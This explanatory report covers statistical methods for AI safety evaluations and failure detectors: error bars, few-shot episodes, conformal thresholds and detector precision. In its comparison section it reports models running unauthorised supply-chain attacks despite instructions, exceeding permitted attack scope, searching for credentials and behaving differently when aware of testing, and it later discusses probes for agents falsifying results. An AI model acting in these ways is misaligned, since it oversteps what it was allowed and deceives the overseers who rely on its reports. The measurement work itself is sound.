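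A developer who wants to claim that a new model is no worse needs a non-inferiority test. Before testing, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate. The claim succeeds only if the upper confidence limit on the increase is below that margin. If both models truly fail 5% of the time, the test needs about 235 separate prompts per model for 80% power with a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 5,900 with a margin of 1 point. The 5-point margin would allow the failure rate to double, so the developer has to defend the margin as well as the result.

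### The best of many systems

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the two systems before seeing any scores. Suppose instead that a developer tests ten versions of a chatbot on 20 prompts each and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all ten versions have a true failure rate of 10%, each has a 12% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one does is 73%. The lowest of the ten measured failure rates averages 1.4%, while the released version's true rate is still 10%.

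This calculation treats the ten scores as independent. Shared prompts usually make the scores rise and fall together, which reduces the effect but rarely removes it. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new prompts. It will score 10% on those on average, because the developer didn't use them to choose it.

Comparing every version with every other also produces false alarms. Ten versions form 45 pairs, and if all are equally safe, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will report about two significant differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0011. In McNemar's test, two versions must then differ on at least 11 prompts instead of six, even if every difference favours the same version. A developer with a small test set does better to choose one comparison in advance, such as the planned release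 against the current model, and test it at the 0.05 threshold.

### Tests that rank the same two models differently

In September 2026, AISI reported a much larger relative gap than the one between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The strength of this comparison depends on the number of runs, which the article does not give.

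The smallest counts that give these percentages are 7 of 24 runs for Astra and 1 of 16 for Sol. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11 for those counts. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest possible counts are 14 and 3 out of 48, with a p-value of 0.006. These counts are illustrations, not guesses at what AISI did. Even with the true counts, the p-value would be too low if groups of runs shared a scenario and the tester treated those runs as independent.

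A significant difference here still wouldn't show which model is safer, because two of OpenAI's tests rank the models in the opposite order. One tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The other is the simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks described in the first section. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software-security company Socket, reports 73 serious flags for Sol in that simulation, compared with the 34 for Astra.

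| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attacks | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's test of staying within scope | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI's coding tasks, serious flags | 0.063% | 0.135% |

The difference in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags were independent and equally likely to fall on either model, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 73 would be about 0.0002. Although the rates are tiny, the simulation has about twice as many tasks as the formula requires to detect a halving of a 0.135% rate.

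The three tests put the models in different situations, and a model can be safer in one and more dangerous in another. Even within the coding simulation, Socket reports that Astra was flagged more often for one behaviour, searching for credentials. AISI names the models' awareness of being tested as the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its own. More runs would narrow the error bar on each row of the table, but an overall ranking also depends on how often each situation arises in real use and how much harm the failures would do.

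## What do the error bars in episodic few-shot evaluation cover?

Unlike the chatbots in the previous section, some safety tools learn from a handful of labelled cases. For example, a developer might put ten labelled incident reports into a language model's prompt, five describing deliberate misbehaviour by an AI agent and five describing honest mistakes, and then ask the model to sort new reports. The model's accuracy will depend both on which ten reports the developer picked and on which new reports it has to sort.

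Researchers in few-shot learning, the study of methods that learn from a few examples, deal with this by repeating the test hundreds of times with different examples. Their error bars are often narrower than one percentage point, even when the dataset has fewer than a thousand items.

### One episode, step by step

An episode is one small artificial task that a researcher builds from a larger labelled dataset. Most of the research uses images, and a typical episode works like this:

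1. Choose 5 classes at random, for example five kinds of texture.
2. From each class, draw 5 images for the support set, from which the method learns, and 15 different images for the query set, on which it is scored.
3. Fit the method to the 25 support images.
4. Let it sort the 75 query images into the five classes, and record the share it gets right.
5. Put all 100 images back and start again.

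One simple method for the third step is the nearest class centroid. A pretrained image model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the researcher averages the five lists for each class. The method assigns each query image to the class with the closest average. If it sorts 60 of the 75 queries correctly, its accuracy in this episode is 80%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

After T episodes, the researcher reports the mean accuracy and an error bar of 1.96 standard errors:

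Ā ± 1.96 × s/√T

Here s is the standard deviation of the T episode accuracies, which measures how much they differ from one another. If s is 6.5 percentage points, 600 episodes give an error bar of ±0.5 points.

The ±0.5 is for the average over all episodes. The spread for a single set of 25 labelled images is much larger, at 6.5 points, although part of it is noise from scoring each episode on 75 queries. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on a particular task. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, 2024) finds that current benchmarks do not reliably measure performance on individual tasks.

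### Where the protocol came from

The word "episode" comes from a training method. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) wanted a network that could recognise a new class from one or a few labelled pictures. They reasoned that training should look like the test, so they trained the network on many small tasks, each with its own classes, support set and queries.

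They also created miniImageNet, which became a standard test. It has 60,000 small colour images in 100 classes, of which they used 80 for training and 20 for testing. Their best network scored 46.6% with one example per class and 60.0% with five, both reported without error bars. Two years later, *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018) gave confidence intervals with its miniImageNet results. *Tiny models from tiny data* (Landolsi and Kahl, 2024) describes 600 episodes with 15 queries per class as typical for this dataset.

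Language researchers were less consistent. *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier studies that used anywhere from 1 to 1,000 test episodes per dataset. The study of GPT-3, an early large language model that could learn a task from examples in its prompt, used only one. A single episode can't show how much the score depends on the choice of examples, however many queries it contains.

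### Six hundred episodes from 840 images

The formula s/√T is right when the episodes are independent. But the researcher puts the images back after each episode, so the same ones keep returning. *Oops, I Sampled It Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects the error bars. One of its datasets has 840 test images of textures. Six hundred episodes of 100 images use 60,000 images, so each test image appears about 71 times on average.

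To see the effect, write m for the mean accuracy over every possible episode from one dataset. A different dataset from the same source would have a different m. The variance of the reported score then has two parts:

Var(Ā) = Var(m) + E[s²]/T

Running more episodes reduces only the second part, and the usual error bar leaves out the first part entirely. Similarly, in an earlier section, rerunning the same prompts did not reduce the differences between prompts. With 60,000 episodes instead of 600, the error bar on the textures would shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.05 points, although the researcher would still have the same 840 images.

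Lafargue and colleagues call the usual error bar a closed interval. It covers the scores that other researchers would get if they drew new episodes from the same images. An open interval is for new images from the same source, which is what most readers want to know about. (The terms have nothing to do with closed and open intervals in mathematics.)

Lafargue and colleagues computed open intervals by removing each image from the dataset after using it. They kept drawing episodes until fewer than five classes had 20 images left. Because this can produce very few episodes, they replaced 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from a small sample.

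They compared the two kinds of interval on nine datasets, using two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO. The table shows some of the results for CLIP with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier. The third column is calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Test images | Average uses per image in 600 episodes | Accuracy, images reused | Accuracy, no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
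| Textures | 840 | 71 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 84.0 ± 4.5 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 40 | 75.8 ± 0.9 | 69.9 ± 5.6 |
| Handwritten characters | 13,180 | 4.6 | 90.6 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 0.9 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 1.5 | 83.0 ± 0.9 | 77.0 ± 0.9 |
| Common objects | 151,545 | 0.4 | 72.3 ± 0.8 | 68.0 ± 0.6 |
| Drawings | 7,710,295 | 0.01 | 75.8 ± 0.7 | 75.5 ± 0.4 |

For the textures, the open interval is almost nine times as wide as the closed one. For the drawings, the open interval is narrower than the closed one, because a dataset of 7.7 million images can supply far more than 600 separate episodes (about 2,000, judging by the interval's width). The preprint says in one sentence that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger than open ones, which is the wrong way round. Across the 36 pairs of intervals it prints, the open interval is on average 4.0 times as wide.

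### How good are the open intervals?

The ±4.5 for the textures comes from very few episodes. The 840 images are enough for eight at most, and the printed accuracies are consistent with seven, since 84.00% is exactly 441 of 525 queries. Averaging over these episodes uses each image only once, either as an example or as a query. Reusing the images in many combinations gets more information out of them, so the 79.6% is probably the better estimate of accuracy on textures, even though its error bar is far too narrow.

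A more realistic error bar for the 79.6% would lie between the two. As a rough guide, if the method sorted each image either correctly every time or wrongly every time, the binomial formula for 840 images would give ±2.7 points, about five times the published figure.

Even the open interval may be too narrow, because Lafargue and colleagues removed images after use but kept the classes. The 840 images belong to only seven kinds of texture, so seven episodes of five classes each use every class five times on average. If some textures are much harder to recognise than others, the interval is a much better guide to accuracy on new pictures of these seven textures than on pictures of an eighth.

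The two averages for traffic signs also differ by six points, and their intervals don't come close to overlapping, although the method and the pool of images were the same. The likely cause is that the classes differ in size. The usual protocol gives each class the same chance of being in an episode. If the researcher removes images as they are used, the small classes run out first and the later episodes contain only the large ones. The two columns would then average over different mixtures of classes, and so estimate different quantities. The drawings fit this explanation, because their episodes used up only a tiny share of the images and the two averages are almost equal.

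### Which method is better?

The goal of most few-shot papers is to show that one method beats another, and the choice of interval can decide the result. Lafargue and colleagues combined the two image models with three ways of fitting a classifier: logistic regression, the nearest class centroid, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole image model in every episode. The six combinations form 15 pairs, which gives 135 comparisons over the nine datasets.

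With closed intervals, 114 of the 135 comparisons had a clear winner, meaning that the two intervals didn't overlap. With open intervals, only 57 did. Lafargue and colleagues then tested both methods on the same episodes, still without reusing images, and computed an interval for the difference in accuracy. This paired test gave a winner in 94 comparisons.

Pairing narrows the interval for the same reason it did for chatbots that shared prompts. In one traffic-sign example, the correlation between two methods' accuracies was 0.675, which would cut the standard error of the difference by 43%.

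But pairing probably doesn't explain all of the increase from 57 to 94, because requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly. For two methods with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, whereas an ordinary unpaired test needs a gap of 2.8. At a correlation of 0.675, pairing reduces the required gap to 1.6.

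In 27 of the 114 comparisons where closed intervals showed a winner, open intervals no longer showed one, but the paired test again found a significant difference. In 12 of the 114, the paired test didn't confirm any difference. In one case, on traffic signs, it reversed the result. Closed intervals showed fine-tuned DINO ahead of CLIP with nearest class centroids, but the paired test showed CLIP significantly ahead.

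Lafargue and colleagues conclude from the reversal that a method can do better on one dataset and worse on the distribution it was drawn from. That is possible, but on the same episodes, pairing changes only the error bar and leaves the average difference the same, so the reversal must come from the change of episodes. The different mix of classes is an obvious possible cause. On traffic signs, moving to episodes without reuse lowers the accuracy of fine-tuned DINO by 9.3 points and fine-tuned CLIP by 7.0, which also changes their order. A developer who sees such a reversal should first check whether both sets of episodes contain the same classes in the same proportions.

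Fine-tuning takes much more computing time than the other two ways of fitting a classifier. In the paired tests, it was significantly better in only 4 of 36 comparisons with the same image model and significantly worse in 14. Lafargue and colleagues caution that other fine-tuning settings might have done better.

### More episodes or more queries?

Some methods are too slow for 600 episodes. Landolsi and Kahl train a small image classifier on thousands of pictures that an image generator makes from the support set. One episode takes 6.4 hours on a single graphics processor, so 600 would take about 160 days. Extra queries add almost no time. miniImageNet has 600 images per class, so a researcher could take five from each class as examples and use the other 595 as queries, instead of the usual 15.

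Landolsi and Kahl work out how far extra queries can make up for fewer episodes. Let P be the number of episodes and Q the number of queries in each, counting all classes together. Each episode has its own true accuracy, which depends on its classes and support set. These true accuracies have a mean a and a standard deviation σ. The formula for repeated runs of the same prompts carries over, with episodes in place of prompts and queries in place of runs:

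Var = (1/P) × [a(1 − a)/Q + (1 − 1/Q)σ²]

More queries reduce the first term, but the variance can never fall below σ²/P.

Their worked example uses LabelHalluc, an earlier method with a mean accuracy of about 0.87 and a σ of about 0.05. They give a variance of 7 × 10⁻⁶ for 600 episodes with 25 queries each. The formula gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for those inputs, but 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ with 75 queries, the usual number for this dataset, so the 25 is probably a mistake. The published error bar for LabelHalluc, ±0.48 points, also fits 75 queries.

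| Episodes | Queries per episode | Variance | 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 25 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | ±0.67 points |
| 600 | 75 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | ±0.50 points |
| 600 | 2,975 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | ±0.40 points |
| 120 | 75 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | ±1.13 points |
| 120 | 2,975 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | ±0.90 points |

Landolsi and Kahl used 120 episodes, with all the remaining images as queries, and report an error bar of ±0.50 points for one of their classifiers. The same design would have given ±0.90 for LabelHalluc (see table). The error bar was smaller for the new classifier mainly because its accuracy varied less between episodes (σ of about 0.028). Even with the extra queries, LabelHalluc would have needed about 380 episodes to match its original precision. A smaller classifier in the same paper had an error bar of ±1.14 points after 120 episodes.

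The formula assumes independent episodes, and the new design departs further from that assumption because it reuses images more. The usual 600 episodes use each of the 12,000 test images about 5 times on average. In the new design, an episode uses every image of its five classes, so 120 episodes use each image about 30 times on average. The ±0.50 is a closed interval, so it doesn't cover how results would vary on new images.

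Bragg and colleagues studied the same trade-off for language tasks. They measured how long their model took to learn from each support set and to answer each query, then looked for the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between episodes and queries per episode. They simulated each design 1,000 times at each of several true mean accuracies from 30% to 95%, letting the accuracy of single episodes vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true mean between 94% and 96% of the time only when there were more than 60 episodes. They chose 90 episodes with about 470 queries each.

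The poor coverage with few episodes comes partly from the formula. If episode accuracies follow a normal distribution, the usual 1.96 standard errors give 88% coverage with five independent episodes. Using Student's t distribution restores coverage to 95% and makes the interval 42% wider. No such correction exists for reused data. The simulation drew fresh outcomes for every episode, but the real benchmark uses the same examples in many episodes. One of its datasets, which contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, has only 500 test examples. Ninety episodes with 100 queries each would use each example 18 times on average.

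If a researcher doesn't reuse any data, extra queries have a price, because they leave fewer images for further episodes. Suppose there are D images and each episode needs s support images and Q queries. The number of episodes is then about D/(s + Q), and putting this into Landolsi and Kahl's formula gives:

Var ≈ (1/D) × [sv/Q + Qσ² + v + sσ²], where v = a(1 − a) − σ²

The first term falls as Q grows and the second rises, so the best number of queries is √(sv/σ²). With 25 support images, a mean accuracy of 80% and a σ of 8 points, the best number is about 24, or five per class. The open interval would be about 14% narrower with five queries per class than with 15.

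Lafargue and colleagues derive an equation of the same form and find similar values on real images. Open intervals were narrowest with about one query per class for one support image per class, five queries for five support images, and seven for ten. Choosing the best number of queries made little practical difference, raising the count of conclusive paired comparisons from 94 to 97. They also recommend publishing the accuracy of every episode and the random seed, so that others can run paired tests on the same episodes.

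### Sixty incidents, a thousand episodes

Safety teams have far fewer labelled cases than image researchers, so they are more tempted to resample them. Suppose the developer from the start of this section has 60 incident reports, of which experts have labelled 30 as deliberate misbehaviour and 30 as honest mistakes. In each episode, the developer puts five random reports of each type into the prompt and asks the model to sort five others of each type. Each episode uses 20 reports, so over a thousand episodes each of the 60 appears about 333 times.

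For simplicity, suppose the examples in the prompt make no difference and the model always sorts the same 48 reports correctly, 24 of each type. The mean accuracy will be close to 80%, with an error bar of ±0.7 points, which would shrink to ±0.07 points after 100,000 episodes. But the developer could have got exactly 80% by testing each report once. The error bar measures only how closely the average over random episodes matches that figure.

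Getting 48 out of 60 correct gives a 95% Wilson interval of 68% to 88% for accuracy on new incidents of the same kind, which is about 14 times as wide as the interval from 1,000 episodes. If several of the reports describe the same agent or software fault, even the Wilson interval is too narrow.

Real models' answers depend on the examples in their prompts, so the error bar also has to include uncertainty from the choice of examples. Sixty reports are enough for only three separate episodes, too few to estimate this uncertainty usefully. If the standard deviation between episodes were 13 points, Student's t distribution would give an error bar of about ±32 points.

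The developer will probably use the model with one fixed prompt, so they need to know its accuracy with that prompt, and its average over all possible prompts matters little. They can choose ten reports for the prompt at random, keep them, and test the model once on the other 50. If it sorts 40 correctly, the Wilson interval for its accuracy with that prompt is 67% to 89%.

Trying several other random sets of ten examples would show how much the model's score depends on the choice of examples. The developer should publish the range of those scores separately, without dividing it by the square root of the number of sets, because all the sets come from the same 60 reports. If the developer then keeps the prompt with the highest score, that score is probably too high, and the developer needs to test the prompt again on new incidents.

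Resampling is even more misleading when the developer compares two models. Suppose model A sorts 48 of the 60 reports correctly and model B sorts 46. They differ on eight reports, with A right on five and B right on three. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.73, so the reports provide almost no evidence that A is better. But if both models sort the same reports in 1,000 paired episodes, the average difference of 3.3 points will be about ten standard errors from zero, even though the models still differ on only those eight reports.

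## How reliable is a failure detector built or tested on a handful of failures?

A developer who has found ten cases of an AI agent deliberately misbehaving might use them to build a detector, a program that flags similar behaviour. An average score over hundreds of episodes measures how well the training method works, but the developer will use only one detector, built from one set of examples. The developer may also have no query set to test it on, because every known failure has gone into the training data.

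### Estimating accuracy from the training examples

In the 2023 version of *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro and two colleagues tested whether a developer in this position can estimate a classifier's accuracy from the support set alone. They used five few-shot methods on three image collections: miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and Meta-Album, which draws on 30 datasets from different fields. In the main experiments, each classifier learned from five images in each of five classes. They then compared four ways of estimating its accuracy from those 25 images:

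- Hold-out sets some of the images aside for testing and trains on the rest.
- Five-fold cross-validation divides the images into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has had its turn.
- Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same with 25 parts of one image each.
- Bootstrapping trains on 25 images drawn with repeats allowed and tests on the rest.

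The "true" accuracy is the accuracy measured on a query set several times larger than the support set. The table gives the average gap between this and the estimate, in percentage points, over the 15 combinations of method and image collection.

| Estimator | Smallest average error | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 7.3 | 19.1 | 27.4 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 4.7 | 9.5 | 14.0 |
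| Leave-one-out | 9.8 | 14.6 | 52.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 10.6 | 17.7 | 43.5 |

Five-fold cross-validation had the smallest error in all 15 combinations, but it was still inaccurate. From the miniImageNet results, Shimabucoro concludes that every pairing of a method with an estimator had at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10 points. The averages suggest slightly better odds for the best pairings. For example, prototypical networks, which use nearest class centroids, had an average error of 9.0 points on miniImageNet with five-fold cross-validation. If those errors were normally distributed, about 37% would exceed 10 points.

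Most of this error comes from having only 25 images. At an accuracy of 66%, a score on 25 independent images has a standard error of 9.5 points, and a score on the usual query set of 75 images has one of 5.5 points. Together these would produce an average error of 8.7 points, almost exactly what the experiment found. (The 4.7 in the table is lower than chance alone should produce and may be a misprint.) The image networks in the study are small and old, but a modern language model with the same accuracy would face the same limit.

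Leave-one-out also unbalances the training set. Removing one image leaves its class with four examples while the others have five, so the classifier is always tested on the class with the fewest examples. For one method, MAML, leave-one-out estimated 17% accuracy on CIFAR-FS when the true accuracy was 70%. A detector trained on five failures and five harmless cases would have the same problem each time the developer held out a failure.

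The errors in the estimates differed enough between methods to distort their ranking. The rank correlation between the estimated and true order of the five methods never rose much above 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. On CIFAR-FS, using the estimates to pick a method for each episode gave an average accuracy of up to 73.4%, compared with 72.1% for always using the best single method. On the other two collections, always using the best single method did better. Shimabucoro's 2024 version concludes more favourably that existing estimates are good enough for choosing a method for each task, though still not for predicting how well it will perform.

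Other researchers have tried to predict accuracy without holding out any cases. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) proposes measures for settings with a few labelled images, some unlabelled ones, or both. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (Bendou, Gripon and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution and predicts the error from the distances between classes. Its predictions were more accurate than leave-one-out estimates, but Shimabucoro's results show that leave-one-out is a weak baseline.

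### An unlucky set of examples

Few-shot methods learn a classifier from a small labelled "support set", and some support sets produce much worse classifiers than others. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched for the best and worst support sets for six few-shot methods on three image datasets. Even with ten examples per class, the worst sets usually made the methods less accurate than random guessing.

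A deliberate search shows how bad a draw can be but not how often such draws occur. *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) instead compared episodes from ordinary testing and found a gap in accuracy of about 50 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest. A gap of that size is typical between the best and worst of 600 episodes if accuracy varies normally with a standard deviation of only 8 points.

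Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, explained much of this variation by the hardness of each episode. They defined hardness as the average log-odds of misclassifying a query, given how its features lie relative to those of the labelled examples. Accuracy fell in a straight line as hardness rose. Calculating hardness requires the correct labels of the queries, so it can help explain why a detector performed badly, but a developer who has no labelled queries can't use it to identify a bad detector.

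For safety, the low end of this spread matters more than the mean. Suppose training method A gives detectors that catch 82% of failures on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points between sets of examples, and method B averages 80% with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores are normally distributed, a developer who needs to catch at least 70% has a 16% chance of falling short with A and a 2% chance with B. A table of average scores would still rank A above B. *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* describes a real case on miniImageNet, where a larger network was better than a smaller one on average but not on hard episodes.

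Estimating the low end of detector performance takes many sets of examples. By the formula for clean tests, the worst of 59 independent draws has a 95% chance of being at or below the 5th percentile. Ten known failures provide only one independent set of ten. The query sets also have to be large, because sensitivity scores measured on 15 failures vary by about 10 points even if all the detectors are equally good.

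### Nine failures out of ten

Suppose the developer later finds ten more failures, mixes them with 990 harmless cases and runs the detector on all 1,000. The detector flags nine of the failures and ten of the harmless cases. Its sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, is 90%.

If a detector catches 9 of 10 failures, the 95% Wilson interval for its catch rate is 60% to 98%. Harmless cases don't narrow this interval, whether there are 990 of them or 99,000. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes about 138 failures. To find that many, the developer would have to label about 13,800 random cases if 1% of cases are failures, or about 1.4 million if 1 in 10,000 are.

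Testers have this problem whenever they split a test set by type of failure. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a detector of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The detector caught 96% of the attacks in a group of 50 records, 89% in a group of 19 and 50% in a group of ten. The paper says none of these groups is large enough to support an estimate. The rates are indeed imprecise, with Wilson intervals of 87–99%, 69–97% and 24–76%.

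Ten cases can still reveal a large gap. The detector caught 48 of 50 attacks in one group but only 5 of 10 in the smallest, a difference with a p-value of 0.0008 by Fisher's exact test. It almost certainly misses a larger share of the kind of attack in the smallest group, but ten cases are too few to estimate precisely how much larger.

Artificial failures can enlarge a small test set, but they may be easier to detect than real ones. In the same audit, the detector caught 86.2% of original malicious records, 97.0% of transformed versions and 99.9% of records labelled synthetic. The overall figure of 94.8% therefore depends on the mix of records. Adding more synthetic records would raise it and narrow its error bar without making the detector any better at catching real attacks.

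### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

Sensitivity doesn't tell a reviewer how many alarms will be worth reading. That share is the precision, and it depends on how common failures are. If a share π of all cases are failures, S is the sensitivity and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that the detector flags), then:

precision = πS / [πS + (1 − π)F]

The detector in the example has S = 90% and F = 10/990, or 1.01%. In a million cases it would produce:

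| Share of failures | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (as in the test) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10,091 | 8.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 10,100 | 0.9% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 113 alarms to find one failure. Both rates in the formula are also uncertain. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.55% to 1.85%, and that uncertainty alone means the precision could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.6%.

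Suppose the detector had flagged none of the 990 harmless cases. Its precision in the test would be 100%, but the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be 0.30%. If 1 in 10,000 cases were failures, its precision could therefore still be as low as 2.9%. To show that at least half of its alarms would be real at that failure rate, the developer would need about 33,300 harmless cases without a false alarm, even if the 90% sensitivity were known exactly.

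*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop in BERT, a small language model, after training it to recognise phishing and spam emails. Its precision fell from 99.2% on a test set in which about half the emails were malicious to 70.7% when 2% were. The formula gives a precision of about 1% if 1 in 10,000 emails is malicious.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold requires only harmless cases, which are usually plentiful. These cases must be new to the detector, because it may give lower scores to harmless cases it was trained on.

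Suppose the developer scores n calibration cases and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. A new harmless case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, assuming no ties. It lies above the threshold in k of those places, so the false-alarm rate averages k/(n + 1). With 99 calibration cases and the threshold at the highest score, the rate averages 1%. Bista and colleagues use this rule, which comes from a method called conformal prediction.

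But that average is taken over many calibration sets, and the developer has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) raise this objection for engineering models in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, noting that a predictor calibrated on few cases can be much less reliable than the average. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate for a threshold set from a single calibration set, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k) in the notation used here.

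When k is 1, the probability that the false-alarm rate is above a limit α is (1 − α)ⁿ, the same formula as for false certification. With 99 calibration cases, there is a 37% chance that the real rate is above 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 cases. For larger k, the developer needs enough cases that a binomial count with n trials and probability α has at most a 5% chance of being below k. The table gives the smallest n for a limit of 1%.

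| Threshold set at | Harmless cases needed | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 299 | 0.33% |
| Second highest | 473 | 0.42% |
| Fifth highest | 913 | 0.55% |
| Tenth highest | 1,568 | 0.64% |

All four designs give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. Having more cases allows a less conservative threshold, so the detector catches more failures. A limit of 0.1% requires about ten times as many cases.

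Bista and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 harmless emails with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. They set the threshold at the 20th highest score, which guarantees the target on average but, if no scores are tied, leaves a 47% chance that the real rate is above 1%. Moving the threshold to the 13th highest score would give 95% confidence that the real rate is no higher than 1%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a cruder guarantee that adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the target, where n is the number of cases and δ is the permitted risk of error. With 2,000 cases and a δ of 5%, the margin is 3 percentage points, which is too large to certify a rate of 1%, but the guarantee covers every possible threshold at once.

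Tied scores make the threshold stricter. Bista and colleagues also asked two general language models for the probability that each email was malicious. GPT-4o gave only ten different values, and a threshold can't separate emails with the same score. The usual method, tuning the threshold on a validation set, gave a sensitivity of 88.7% but a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, above the 1% target. The conformal rule had to use a stricter threshold, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but the sensitivity to 56.4%. Averaging three sampled scores per email gave 105 different values, and the sensitivity rose to 73.2% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

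The guarantee also requires harmless cases in use to resemble those in the calibration set. Bista and colleagues state that if no set of possible cases differs in probability by more than ε between calibration and use, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most ε. For a target of 1%, a mismatch of one percentage point could double the rate. Even without a mismatch, the guarantee doesn't cover sensitivity, which the developer can measure only with real failures.

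### Error bars for F1 and the area under the curve

Accuracy is a poor summary when failures are rare. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests classifiers on data in which 3.7% of the cases are harmful, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 96.3% accurate. The paper gives more weight to F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. With c failures caught, m missed and f false alarms, the formula is:

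F1 = 2c/(2c + m + f)

The detector with nine failures caught, one missed and ten false alarms has an F1 of 18/29, or 62%. F1 isn't an average over independent cases, so the usual standard error doesn't apply. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for such scores. For F1 there is also a shortcut, because it depends only on q = c/(c + m + f), the share of caught failures among all cases that were either failures or flagged:

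F1 = 2q/(1 + q)

Here q is 9 out of 20, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 66%. Putting those limits into the formula gives an interval of 41% to 79% for F1. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior over the four possible outcomes gives nearly the same range, 39% to 78%. Both intervals apply only to the proportion of failures in the test. If 1 in 10,000 cases were failures, the same detector would have an F1 of about 2%.

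The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the mix of failures and harmless cases or on any one threshold. With 10 failures and 990 harmless cases, the tester can compare 9,900 pairs, but they are far from independent because each failure appears in 990 of them.

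To get an error bar for an AUC based on ten failures, the tester can find the share of harmless cases that each failure outranks. The AUC is the average of the ten shares, and when harmless cases are plentiful, its standard error is roughly their standard deviation divided by √10. Suppose nine failures each outrank 99.5% of the harmless cases and the tenth outranks only half. The AUC is 0.95 and the standard error 0.05, so the textbook interval extends above 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting back gives 0.73 to 0.99. Nearly all of the error bar comes from the tenth failure. Without it, the nine remaining shares would be equal and the standard error would be close to zero.

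A detector with a high AUC can also miss many failures at the false-alarm rates a developer can tolerate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests activation probes, which are small classifiers that use the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. It applies the probes to one model as that model processes records of another model's work as an agent. The probe for falsified results had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

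Those false-alarm rates are per turn, but the detection rates are per run. If turns were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% false-alarm setting. Anyone calculating precision from these rates would first have to convert them to the same unit.

### Safety detectors trained on few examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect either spam or dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples (examples of what the probe should detect). They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty), and repeated each experiment with ten random divisions of the data.

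Using all the negatives raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty, and sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 points respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC almost disappeared. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to different data. On text-message spam, the AUC rose by 0.012 but sensitivity fell by 3.1 points.

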